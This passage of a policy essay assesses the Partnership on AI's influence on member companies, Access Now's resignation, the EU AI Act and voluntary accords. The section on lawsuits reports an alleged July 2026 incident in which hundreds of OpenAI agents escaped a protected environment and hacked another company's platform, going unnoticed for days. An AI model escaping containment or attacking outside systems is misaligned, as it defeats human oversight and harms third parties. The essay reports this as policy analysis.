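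DeepMind might eventually have written rules of its own without the Partnership. It already had a committee that reviewed experiments on human participants, and a review process for any project involving human data. According to the Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*, some researchers were already looking for ways to share good practice across the company. But others worried about the cost and extra time, and the Partnership's white paper gave those who wanted change an existing standard to support their case. The Partnership probably led DeepMind to adopt rules sooner, and in more detail, than it would have on its own.

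This is fairly good evidence of influence, although both accounts come from organisations that took part. Paterson and Hawkins wrote that the new process had improved the workers' experience, but they did not report what workers earned before and after, or how many got a rise. The change also meant that DeepMind had to pay more for a service it kept buying, rather than give up a product.

The Partnership on AI also wrote in its 2023 annual report, published in March 2024, that OpenAI had committed to the same guidelines for its work on GPT-4. The Partnership called this a change in practice but did not describe what OpenAI had done differently, so the example shows only a commitment.

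### Labelling AI-generated media

The Synthetic Media Framework has produced far more documentation. Ten organisations backed it at its launch in February 2023, according to the Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. The number later rose to 18, and all of them had to report on how they used the framework.

Leibowicz and Cardona, who both worked for the Partnership, reviewed the first 11 reports in *From Principles to Practices* (2024). They wrote that the Partnership could not strictly mandate the guidelines but could enforce the duty to report. They also acknowledged that technology companies often promote voluntary governance to hold off regulation. Supporters could choose to describe either a single hard decision or their general policy, and the Partnership had to push for more detail.

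OpenAI's report on provenance, meaning information about where an image came from, is revealing because the company explained its reasons. A developer can attach this information to the file as metadata, hide a watermark in the image, or build a classifier, a program that estimates whether a particular model made the image. In the Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), OpenAI said it had chosen to start with a classifier. In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on unaltered images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and more than 95 per cent accurate after common edits such as cropping.

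The report's title overstates what it describes. A classifier adds nothing to an image, and OpenAI intended to decide who could use it, so an ordinary viewer would have learned nothing from it. OpenAI later said that it did start adding provenance metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, as the Partnership had recommended. But it also had other reasons to act, citing a July 2023 commitment to the White House and a wish to match or exceed other companies' promises. In 2022, before the Framework existed, it had also hired a researcher to work on watermarks for text.

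OpenAI found the Framework least helpful on its hardest choices. It wanted guidance on whether accuracy should matter more than public access and on who should be allowed to use a detection tool, but the Framework covered neither question. OpenAI did say that writing the report had prompted a useful review of its own decisions, and it later referred readers to the report in one of its own posts. On this evidence, the Partnership helped OpenAI think about provenance, but OpenAI would probably have adopted some form of it anyway.

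TikTok gave the Framework more credit. It began asking users to disclose realistic AI-generated content and added a switch for doing so. The Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* records that the Framework gave TikTok a set of references on harmful uses, and that TikTok responded to its advice on disclosure. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) cites the Framework again, reports that the company had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos, and announces that it was becoming a sponsor of the Partnership. The guidance plausibly shaped TikTok's policy, but TikTok was not on the Partnership's lists of Partners for 2023 or 2025, so this is evidence of influence over a supporter of the Framework rather than a member.

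The evidence that the Partnership influenced Meta is weaker. In February 2024, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) reported that Meta said its standards were in line with the Partnership's best practices, but they could match even if the Partnership's guidance had no effect on Meta's decision. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) attributed Meta's new approach to recommendations from its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions.

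Meta started marking posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. Creators were surprised to find the label on photographs with only minor AI edits, and in July Meta had to change it to "AI info". The title of the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* attributes the change to users, and complaints from photographers apparently got a quicker result than the Framework had.

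### How well the labels work

Outside audits show how far labelling practice had changed by 2026. In October 2025 the online publication Indicator put 516 posts containing AI-generated images or video on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, and the table shows the results of that second audit.

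| Platform | Owner backed the Framework? | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | about 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | about 33% |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105) |

Pinterest was not on the Partnership's 2025 list of Partners and did not write a case study for the Framework, yet it tied for first place in March and had come first in October. If the Framework were the main reason platforms label AI content, its supporters should do better than a company that never signed it. The comparison gives no sign that signing made a company better at labelling, though five platforms are too few to settle the question, and labelling may be easier for Pinterest because people use it differently.

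Still, all the platforms except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding provenance metadata more consistently. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's adoption of provenance signals therefore had a practical effect, whatever prompted it. But labelling laws were approaching in California and the European Union, so the improvement may be due more to legislation than to voluntary guidance.

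The problem extended beyond social media. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8 per cent. Many of these systems came from companies with no link to the Partnership, so the figures are weak evidence about its members in particular. But the Framework had not made labelling normal across the industry two years after its launch.

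Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on the Framework, told Indicator in October 2025 that its findings proved the need for "rigorous verification", and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". Companies' reports about themselves had evidently not provided that verification.

### Releasing large models

The Partnership's main example from before the chatbot boom also involves Meta. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a large language model, and the Partnership says the company cited its guidance on publishing AI research responsibly. Meta released the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its code, and a full logbook of its training, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

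Publishing the logbook was an act of openness, but citing the guidance does not show which decisions it affected. Meta said it was working with the Partnership to establish norms for when and how to release such models, and a company that helps write a norm may follow it because it already agreed with it. To show influence, Meta would have to name something it had planned to publish and then withheld, or had planned to withhold and then published.

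In October 2023, the Partnership on AI released guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, with contributors from Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere (Partnership on AI, 2023). In its annual report for that year, the Partnership counted more than ten endorsements of the guidance and three citations by Partners in their own work. One endorsement came from Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta and was a vice-chair of the Partnership's board. The Partnership did not explain in the report what the three Partners had done besides cite the guidance.

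The guidance had been out for only a few months by then, but later evidence on openness is not encouraging. In a 2026 review of 13 developers, the Partnership found uneven progress in documenting the effects of their models. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly let developers disclose information privately.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The areas where companies disclosed least included how people use the models and the effects of that use. Some of the fall may come from new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so it does not prove that the Partnership's members became more secretive. But if the Partnership's guidance was making developers more open about the effects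 of their models, the change was too small to show in the industry average.

These audits and scores assess companies but don't measure the Partnership's influence on them. An evaluation of the Partnership would need to record what members and similar non-members did before a guideline appeared and compare how each group changed afterwards. The Partnership's planned annual report on progress could do some of this. People from inside and outside the Partnership's community will guide the report's methods.

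### Facial recognition and the protests of 2020

In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of the Partnership, each announced a pause in selling facial recognition to police in the United States. VentureBeat said both pauses were temporary and came during the largest protests in the country's history, which followed the police killing of George Floyd. None of the changes linked to the Partnership's guidance went as far as a public promise to stop sales, even temporarily.

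The Partnership had taken no position on facial recognition, so neither company could have been following its advice. The timing strongly suggests that the protests influenced both companies, although such decisions rarely have only one reason. The ACLU and other groups had been campaigning against the technology for some time, and the protests may have made their arguments harder to ignore.

No employee of either company is on record as saying that the Partnership's workshops made them readier to argue for a pause in June. The workshops may still have had that effect, since some employees had spent the winter discussing misidentification there with human rights groups.

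The pauses were only a partial success for the protesters. They covered one kind of customer in one country, and because they were voluntary, the companies could end them once public pressure eased. Still, that pressure got more from Amazon and Microsoft in a few weeks than the Partnership is known to have got from them in nearly four years.

### Influence that is hard to see

The three questions may be unfair to the Partnership, because much of its influence could be informal. An engineer who hears a human rights group describe a danger may design a product differently without citing a guideline. The employer would have no recommendation to endorse and nothing to announce, and might not know why the design had changed.

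The Partnership on AI says that conversations among members at its 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard for provenance metadata OpenAI, Google and TikTok now use. If that is true, those conversations may have affected more products than all the Partnership's written guidance. But this is the Partnership's own account, and engineers at several companies were already working on the same problem and might have found one another without it. Joining the coalition also doesn't guarantee that a company will use the standard in all its products. Meta sits on the steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to be adding the coalition's metadata to images from its own AI website.

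Small groups also gain access to companies. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* argues that many of the people the Partnership brings together would rarely meet otherwise. In it, Sam Gregory of WITNESS said that companies built social media without consulting civil society or human rights defenders, and that the resulting structures were harmful. Eric Horvitz said that early consultation on AI can catch problems such as discrimination before developers build them into a system. The foundation has given the Partnership $2.6 million since 2017, so it had an interest in presenting the work favorably. The argument for early access is still sound, because a small charity has a much better chance of changing a design than of getting a finished product withdrawn.

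WITNESS did affect the Partnership's guidance. In its case study for the Framework, it proposed stronger wording on getting consent from real people whose likeness appears in AI-generated media, while allowing for cases where consent is impossible or unnecessary. Leibowicz and Cardona listed consent among the subjects they would address in future versions. The Partnership gave a human rights group a way to help revise a document that Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed, instead of having to persuade each company separately.

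But a change to the document does not mean that the companies changed what they do. Gregory had worked with the Partnership for at least six years when Indicator published its first audit, and he still said technology executives were "not taking seriously" the damage that AI-generated media was doing to people's ability to tell what is real. He was talking about the industry, not the Partnership, and he may well think the companies would have behaved worse without it. Still, he is the Partnership's most useful witness on access, and his comments suggest that the companies have not listened enough.

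The main objection to informal influence is that people cannot rely on it if they cannot observe it. A small charity deciding whether the Partnership deserves its time, or a legislator deciding whether companies are improving without a law, cannot base that decision on private changes that may or may not have happened. And if the Partnership could always answer a lack of visible results by pointing to invisible ones, no evidence could show that it had failed to influence its members.

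Informal influence can also disappear when people change jobs. In its 2023 annual report, the Partnership quoted Dave Willner, by then OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, praising its recommendations on synthetic media. OpenAI continued to support the Framework after he left. But a company whose good conduct depends on one persuaded employee may behave differently under a successor, whereas DeepMind's review process can continue after its designers leave.

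Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private, but the Partnership could respect those reasons and still publish more. It could ask every member each year whether it had changed a product, a contract or an internal procedure because of the Partnership's work, check a sample of the answers, and publish the totals without names. A result such as "four companies out of 20 changed a procedure" would not embarrass any particular company, and it would help a group like Access Now judge whether staying was worthwhile.

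## Did leaving achieve more than staying would have?

Access Now's resignation had little visible effect on the Partnership. The groups that shared its views on facial recognition and stayed did not get the Partnership to back a ban either. Part of what Access Now wanted became law in Europe, but it had campaigned for that before it resigned, as one member of a large coalition. Very little of the credit can therefore go to its resignation.

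### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit hurts an organisation that needs what its members bring, usually money, just as a shop that keeps losing customers has to improve or close.

Hirschman was interested in cases where this fails. Nigeria's railways ran badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so railway managers no longer heard from the people who would have complained loudest. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing those customers put little pressure on managers to improve.

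But he thought the possibility of exit could make voice stronger, because managers take a complaint more seriously when the member making it might leave. The threat works only while the member is still there, and only if the managers know what would persuade the member to stay.

Staying also carries a risk. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, heard them out and carried on as before. A human rights group in the Partnership could end up in a similar position, invited to every workshop to argue for a ban without changing what the companies do.

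### What the Partnership lost

Access Now was not one of the companies whose contributions supported the Partnership, so its departure did not reduce the budget. Other non-profits did not follow it in large numbers. The Partnership reported 52 non-profit Partners for 2020, and the regional figures in its *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) add up to 53 a year later. Over the same period, the number of companies fell from 17 to 15 and academic Partners from 26 to 24. A few non-profits may have left and been replaced, but the totals rule out a large net loss.

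The Partnership lost some expertise and credibility when Access Now left. A body that depends on company money needs independent critics among its members for outsiders to trust it, but one group out of more than 50 adds only a little of that trust, particularly while the ACLU and Amnesty International remain. If the ten best-known rights groups had resigned together, the Partnership would have struggled to keep calling itself a multistakeholder body. A researcher at the MIT Media Lab proposed such a joint exit in 2018, but it never happened.

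The resignation did bring some public scrutiny. Lyons had to defend the Partnership's record to a reporter. She also acknowledged, according to VentureBeat, that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies and had no steering committee on the subject. A congressional subcommittee had just accused Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all Partners, of holding monopoly power. Access Now's letter did not mention monopoly, but Lyons might not have faced a question about concentrated power that week without the resignation.

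Access Now does not seem to have used the threat of leaving. In its letter, it announced a decision it had already made and set no condition for reversing it, though it may have given warnings in private. A threat would have been pointless on bans, since Access Now believed the Partnership could never agree to them, but it might have worked on consultation. Access Now could have said publicly that it would leave in six months unless, say, five member companies adopted a procedure for consulting rights groups before launching surveillance products. A refusal would at least have produced clearer evidence than the letter did.

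In 2021 the Partnership made some changes relevant to Access Now's complaints. It revised its process to give Partners more ways to take part, listed changes in Partners' practice among its four goals, and in November appointed its first head of inclusive research and design. It did not connect these changes with the resignation. They would probably have come anyway, because the Partnership had a new chief executive, was rewriting its strategy, and had been planning work on inclusion before Access Now left.

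Access Now gave up its place in the Partnership's working groups when it left, but it kept some contact with the Partnership and the people in those groups. In 2021, the Partnership's staff gave talks or workshops at several conferences, including Access Now's RightsCon.

### Who stayed

The ACLU, Amnesty and the EFF, which also wanted bans on facial recognition, were still members when Access Now resigned, as was Human Rights Watch. All four knew roughly what Access Now knew about the Partnership's silence on the subject, but none publicly resigned with it.

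The Partnership on AI's 2025 list of Partners still includes the ACLU and other groups that often criticise the industry, such as Article 19, which defends free expression, and the research institute Data & Society. It also includes the MIT Media Lab, which decided in 2018 to stay. The EFF, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch are not on the list.

None of those three has publicly given a reason for leaving, so their departures shouldn't be counted as protests. A membership can end because a budget shrinks or the employee who attended the meetings takes another job. First Draft, a non-profit that studied misinformation, was a Partner in 2020 and is also missing from the 2025 list, but it closed in 2022.

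There is a small reason to doubt that the EFF left in protest. Before it joined the Partnership, it had left two other multistakeholder bodies in protest and publicly explained why both times, so it would probably have announced a third protest. The reasons for Amnesty's and Human Rights Watch's absence are unknown.

Staying did not stop these groups from campaigning or going to court. In May 2020 the ACLU, then a Partner, sued Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it found online. The ACLU did not need the Partnership's agreement or help to sue. Under a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed not to sell access to the database to most private businesses in the United States.

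### Access Now in Europe

Access Now had tried staying in another body whose work disappointed it, the European Commission's expert group on AI, where Fanny Hidvegi represented it. The group's members drew up a list of red lines while drafting their ethics guidelines, but the published version contained no prohibitions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had worked on the list, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the red lines were removed under pressure from industry, and called the result ethics washing.

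Access Now criticised the guidelines but kept its seat. In June 2019 the same group published a second set of recommendations, advising governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals and warning against disproportionate surveillance. This was much less than Access Now wanted, but two years later the Commission included a ban on social scoring by public authorities in its proposal for an AI law. Others had also called for such a ban, and there is no way to tell how much Hidvegi contributed to either text.

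Access Now had a better reason to stay in the expert group than in the Partnership. The group advised an institution that could propose laws, so even a weak sentence in its report might end up in a binding rule. The Partnership could at most use its papers to advise companies and governments, and it had decided not to advise them on facial recognition.

After resigning, Access Now concentrated on governments, as it had said it would. It joined Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance coordinated by EDRi. The campaign's petition for a European law needed a million signatures and fell far short. In June 2021 Access Now, Amnesty, EDRi, Human Rights Watch and others published an open letter calling for a worldwide ban on the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, and more than 170 organisations signed it. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had stayed in the Partnership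 when Access Now resigned, but the three still worked together on the letter.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table compares the Act with Access Now's main demands from 2020.

| What Access Now wanted | What the Act does | What remains legal or outside it |
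|---|---|---|
| A ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places | Bans live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Searches of recorded footage, under conditions; private uses, which fall under data protection law |
| A ban on predictive policing | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Predictions about places; tools that support a human assessment based on facts about a crime |
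| A ban on the general scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, by companies as well as governments | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| A ban on systems that claim to read emotions | Bans them at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Most other uses, including by police and border guards |
| A ban on autonomous lethal weapons | Nothing | All military uses |
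| Human rights impact assessments for every AI system | Requires them from public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Most other systems |

The exceptions for facial recognition are wide. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each one. The Act also exempts national security altogether.

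Access Now called the Act a failure for human rights when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. That seems too harsh a judgment of the Act's prohibitions. In 2019 no European law banned social scoring or emotion recognition at work by name, and now companies can face very large fines for either. But the criticism is fair on the demand that mattered most to Access Now when it left the Partnership. It had argued that police should never have the power to scan a crowd for faces, and the Act sets out how governments may grant that power.

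Enforcement is uncertain as well. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. Rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the images, because the Act's ban covers only identification without significant delay. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover searches of recorded footage, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

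Nobody can isolate how much of this Access Now brought about, because so many others wanted the same thing. EDRi, Amnesty and dozens of smaller groups also took part in the campaign. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities, which have official standing that campaigners lack, called for a general ban on facial recognition in public places. In 2023, the Parliament voted for a nearly complete ban on live identification, and national governments, which wanted the technology for their police, negotiated the exceptions.

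The resignation's share is smaller still. Access Now had been calling for bans while it was a Partner, and the Commission's first proposal, which already included a partial ban on live identification, appeared only six months after the letter. The resignation gave Access Now some staff time and perhaps a clearer public position. An employee who no longer had to comment on the Partnership's drafts could spend those hours on the Parliament's amendments. That helps a small policy team, but it cannot have decided what went into the law.

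### Two earlier walkouts

The EFF had left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2013. Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded the GNI in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand censorship or users' data. Its member companies, unlike those in the Partnership, agreed to let independent assessors examine how they kept their commitments.

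That June, Edward Snowden had revealed how the National Security Agency collected data from American technology companies. The EFF said it was no longer confident that the GNI's companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems, because the government had forbidden them to share crucial information. It would not keep signing joint statements under those conditions. So the EFF blamed government secrecy more than the companies, and it acknowledged that the GNI had accomplished a good deal in five years.

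The GNI carried on after the EFF left. In January 2014 it published its first full assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo and found that all three were meeting their commitments. But the assessors had been unable to look at secret national security demands, which was the gap the EFF had objected to. Later that month the US government agreed to let companies publish rough figures for such demands, after Google, Microsoft and others had taken it to court and Snowden's documents had caused months of public anger. The EFF's departure may have added a little to the pressure, but it certainly was not the main cause.

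The second walkout is closer to Access Now's case because it was about facial recognition. In February 2014 an agency of the US Commerce Department began bringing companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for commercial uses of the technology. Nine advocates and groups, including the ACLU, the EFF and the Consumer Federation of America, left together in June 2015. They explained in a joint statement that the companies would not accept even the minimal rule that people should be able to walk down a public street without being identified by name by companies they had never heard of.

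Most of the leading privacy groups left these talks together, as non-profits never did at the Partnership, but the talks continued. The remaining participants, mainly from industry, finished the code in June 2016, and it did not require companies to get people's consent before identifying them. By leaving, the privacy groups lost any chance of strengthening the text. But that chance was probably small after 16 months without agreement on the basic point, and their absence made it harder for companies to present the code as approved by privacy advocates.

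Consent did become a legal requirement in one place, Illinois, but the walkout played no part in that. The state passed a law in 2008, before the Commerce Department's talks, that lets people sue companies for collecting scans of their faces without permission. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, and in November 2021, with regulators also watching, it announced that it would shut down its facial recognition system.

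Two of the groups that left in 2015 soon joined the companies in the Partnership. The ACLU was already a Partner when the EFF joined in December 2017, according to Axios' *Google, Facebook's AI group adds new members* (2017). Evidently they had not given up on multistakeholder bodies. The Partnership also asked less of them than the other two bodies had. The GNI required the EFF to put its name to joint statements, and the Commerce Department wanted a code that its participants had agreed on. Because the Partnership does not attribute its papers to particular members, a group can disagree with a paper and remain a Partner without seeming to contradict itself. This makes it easier for members to stay, but also easier for the Partnership to ignore their objections.

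### Taking the companies to court

Some non-profits have since taken a much more forceful approach. On 12 November 2026, four of them, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI direct research into more capable systems on its own.

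The Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. It argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and it quotes warnings from the companies' own chief executives. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

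To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a charity worried about a future catastrophe. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance, but the companies will surely contest it.

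The day after the lawsuit was filed, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, and there has been no news of a ruling since. A complete freeze looks unlikely, because judges are usually reluctant to halt an entire line of business over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked lawyers whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, and they urged caution.

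The plaintiffs might gain something even if they lose the case. If the judge lets it proceed, they can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which no member of the Partnership has ever been able to do. They can also sue companies that never joined. Google, Meta and OpenAI were on the Partnership's 2025 list, but Anthropic and SpaceX were not. None of the four plaintiffs was on it either, so they had no membership to give up. They wrote in the complaint that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That argument would apply to the Partnership's voluntary norms as much as to a company's own policies.

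An earlier case against OpenAI suggests what legal pressure might achieve. Florida sued the company in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after this request OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The judge had not ruled, and the July escape had already given OpenAI an obvious reason to pause, so Florida's request may have had little to do with the decision. Still, no company is known to have paused training because of anything the Partnership published.

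### Staying or leaving

The case for staying is better than Access Now's letter suggests, because membership required very little of a group except time. A member did not have to endorse the Partnership's papers, and it could still criticise Amazon or go to court. It could also comment on drafts, as WITNESS did on consent, and meet the engineers building the systems. An organisation that wants companies to label AI-generated video properly, or to pay data workers better, can make progress that way.

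Access Now wanted companies to stop selling certain products, and there is little reason to think staying longer would have helped. The ACLU, which was larger and better known, stayed and had a seat on the board, but the Partnership is not known to have endorsed a ban on facial recognition since Access Now left. If the ACLU could not persuade the Partnership, Access Now probably could not have either.

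Staff time is also scarcer in a small group. Suppose Access Now had two people working on AI in Europe and one of them spent a day a week on the Partnership. That would have taken a tenth of their combined time while the EU was writing the first broad law on AI. The ACLU could have spared the same day much more easily.

Companies also could no longer cite Access Now as a fellow member after it left, but Amazon could still mention the ACLU. The companies would have noticed a loss only if several well-known groups had left at once, and the 2015 walkout suggests that the companies might have carried on without those groups even then.

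On balance, Access Now was probably right to leave, mainly because it had better uses for its staff. It could have made more of the decision by announcing its conditions and a deadline in advance, naming the companies that failed to meet them, and asking Amnesty and the EFF to set the same deadline. The ACLU and the other rights groups that are still Partners could do this now, and the Partnership would have more to lose if they left than it did when Access Now left.

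## When do voluntary bodies lead to rules that bind companies?

The Partnership cannot punish a company for ignoring its guidance, but others with more power sometimes enforce a voluntary norm. Legislators can copy it into law. A regulator can treat following the norm as evidence that a company is obeying an existing law. A customer or a trade union can insist on the norm in a contract, and a consumer protection agency can punish a company that publicly promises to follow it and then doesn't.

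### From promise to rule

Britain turned a voluntary norm on climate reporting into law. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, through which the largest economies coordinate their financial regulators, set up a task force on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Michael Bloomberg led it, and most of its members came from banks, insurers, investment firms, accountancy firms and other large companies. In 2017 it recommended 11 voluntary disclosures. The task force later reviewed the 2021 reports of more than 1,400 large companies and found that 80 per cent made at least one of the disclosures but only 4 per cent made all 11. In April 2022 Britain made similar disclosures compulsory for more than 1,300 of its largest companies and financial institutions.

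It helped that regulators had asked for the recommendations and that investors wanted comparable figures. Companies founded the Partnership, and no regulator was waiting for its guidance.

A regulator can also give a code legal weight without any change in the law. The law sets a broad duty, such as reducing serious risks, and the code describes one way to fulfil it. Companies that follow the code can show more easily that they are complying, while those that refuse to sign must still fulfil the duty and convince the regulator in some other way. The European Union took this approach with the most capable AI models.

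Clothing brands accepted a binding contract after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Until then, many brands had relied on voluntary codes and private audits. More than 200 brands eventually signed an agreement on factory safety that let trade unions take them to arbitration. The unions brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair dangerous factories. DeepMind's rule on paying data workers a living wage would similarly become binding if DeepMind put it into contracts that the workers could enforce.

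The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer law against Google in 2012, and Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle the charges. Google had tracked people using Apple's Safari browser with advertising cookies after telling them it would not. In its complaint, the FTC also cited Google's claim that it followed an advertising industry group's voluntary code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A company without an earlier order would probably have been told only to stop.

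Consumer law is useful only when a promise is specific enough for someone to prove that a company broke it. Members of the Partnership say they "endeavor to uphold" its tenets, and a lawyer would struggle to prove that a company had not tried. A promise to publish a risk assessment before releasing a model is much easier to enforce.

### A reason to wait

Voluntary schemes can also delay a law. If companies seem to be dealing with a problem, legislators may turn to other issues and voters may stop pressing them. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), a set of experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Learning about even a modest voluntary environmental programme made all three groups less supportive of strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had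 joined.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, which may differ from how legislators vote. Still, they suggest that wide membership, which any voluntary body needs for its norms to matter, also makes a law seem less necessary.

The Trump administration has openly favoured voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 the president and six AI companies announced an accord on the most powerful systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils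 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord may yet become binding, because the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It became more specific on 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of its goals, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called it nonbinding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Anyone will soon be able to ask whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each hired an auditor, and a missed date would give critics a good argument for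 a law.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of non-profits warned the Senate against relying on promises like these. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they welcomed the companies' recent commitments to openness but said these were "ultimately only voluntary". They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. One of the signatories, the Future of Life Institute, is a Partner.

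Members of Congress still put forward two tougher bills within ten weeks of the accord. It will become clearer in 2027 whether the accord makes those bills harder to pass.

### Evidence from other industries

The best-known study of a voluntary scheme without sanctions concerns the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. The association sent no outside inspectors to check on them in the early years.

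Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the US government's register of toxic emissions, covering about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. After the programme began, its members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than firms outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

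Firms with worse prospects may have been keener to join, so the comparison does not prove that joining made firms pollute more. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on more than 3,000 plants up to 2001. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

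But the same two researchers found in a separate study that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly 70 per cent. The likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary norm works best when it helps a company do what is already in its interest. An AI developer has more reason of its own to stop thieves from copying its model than to delay a profitable release because of a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

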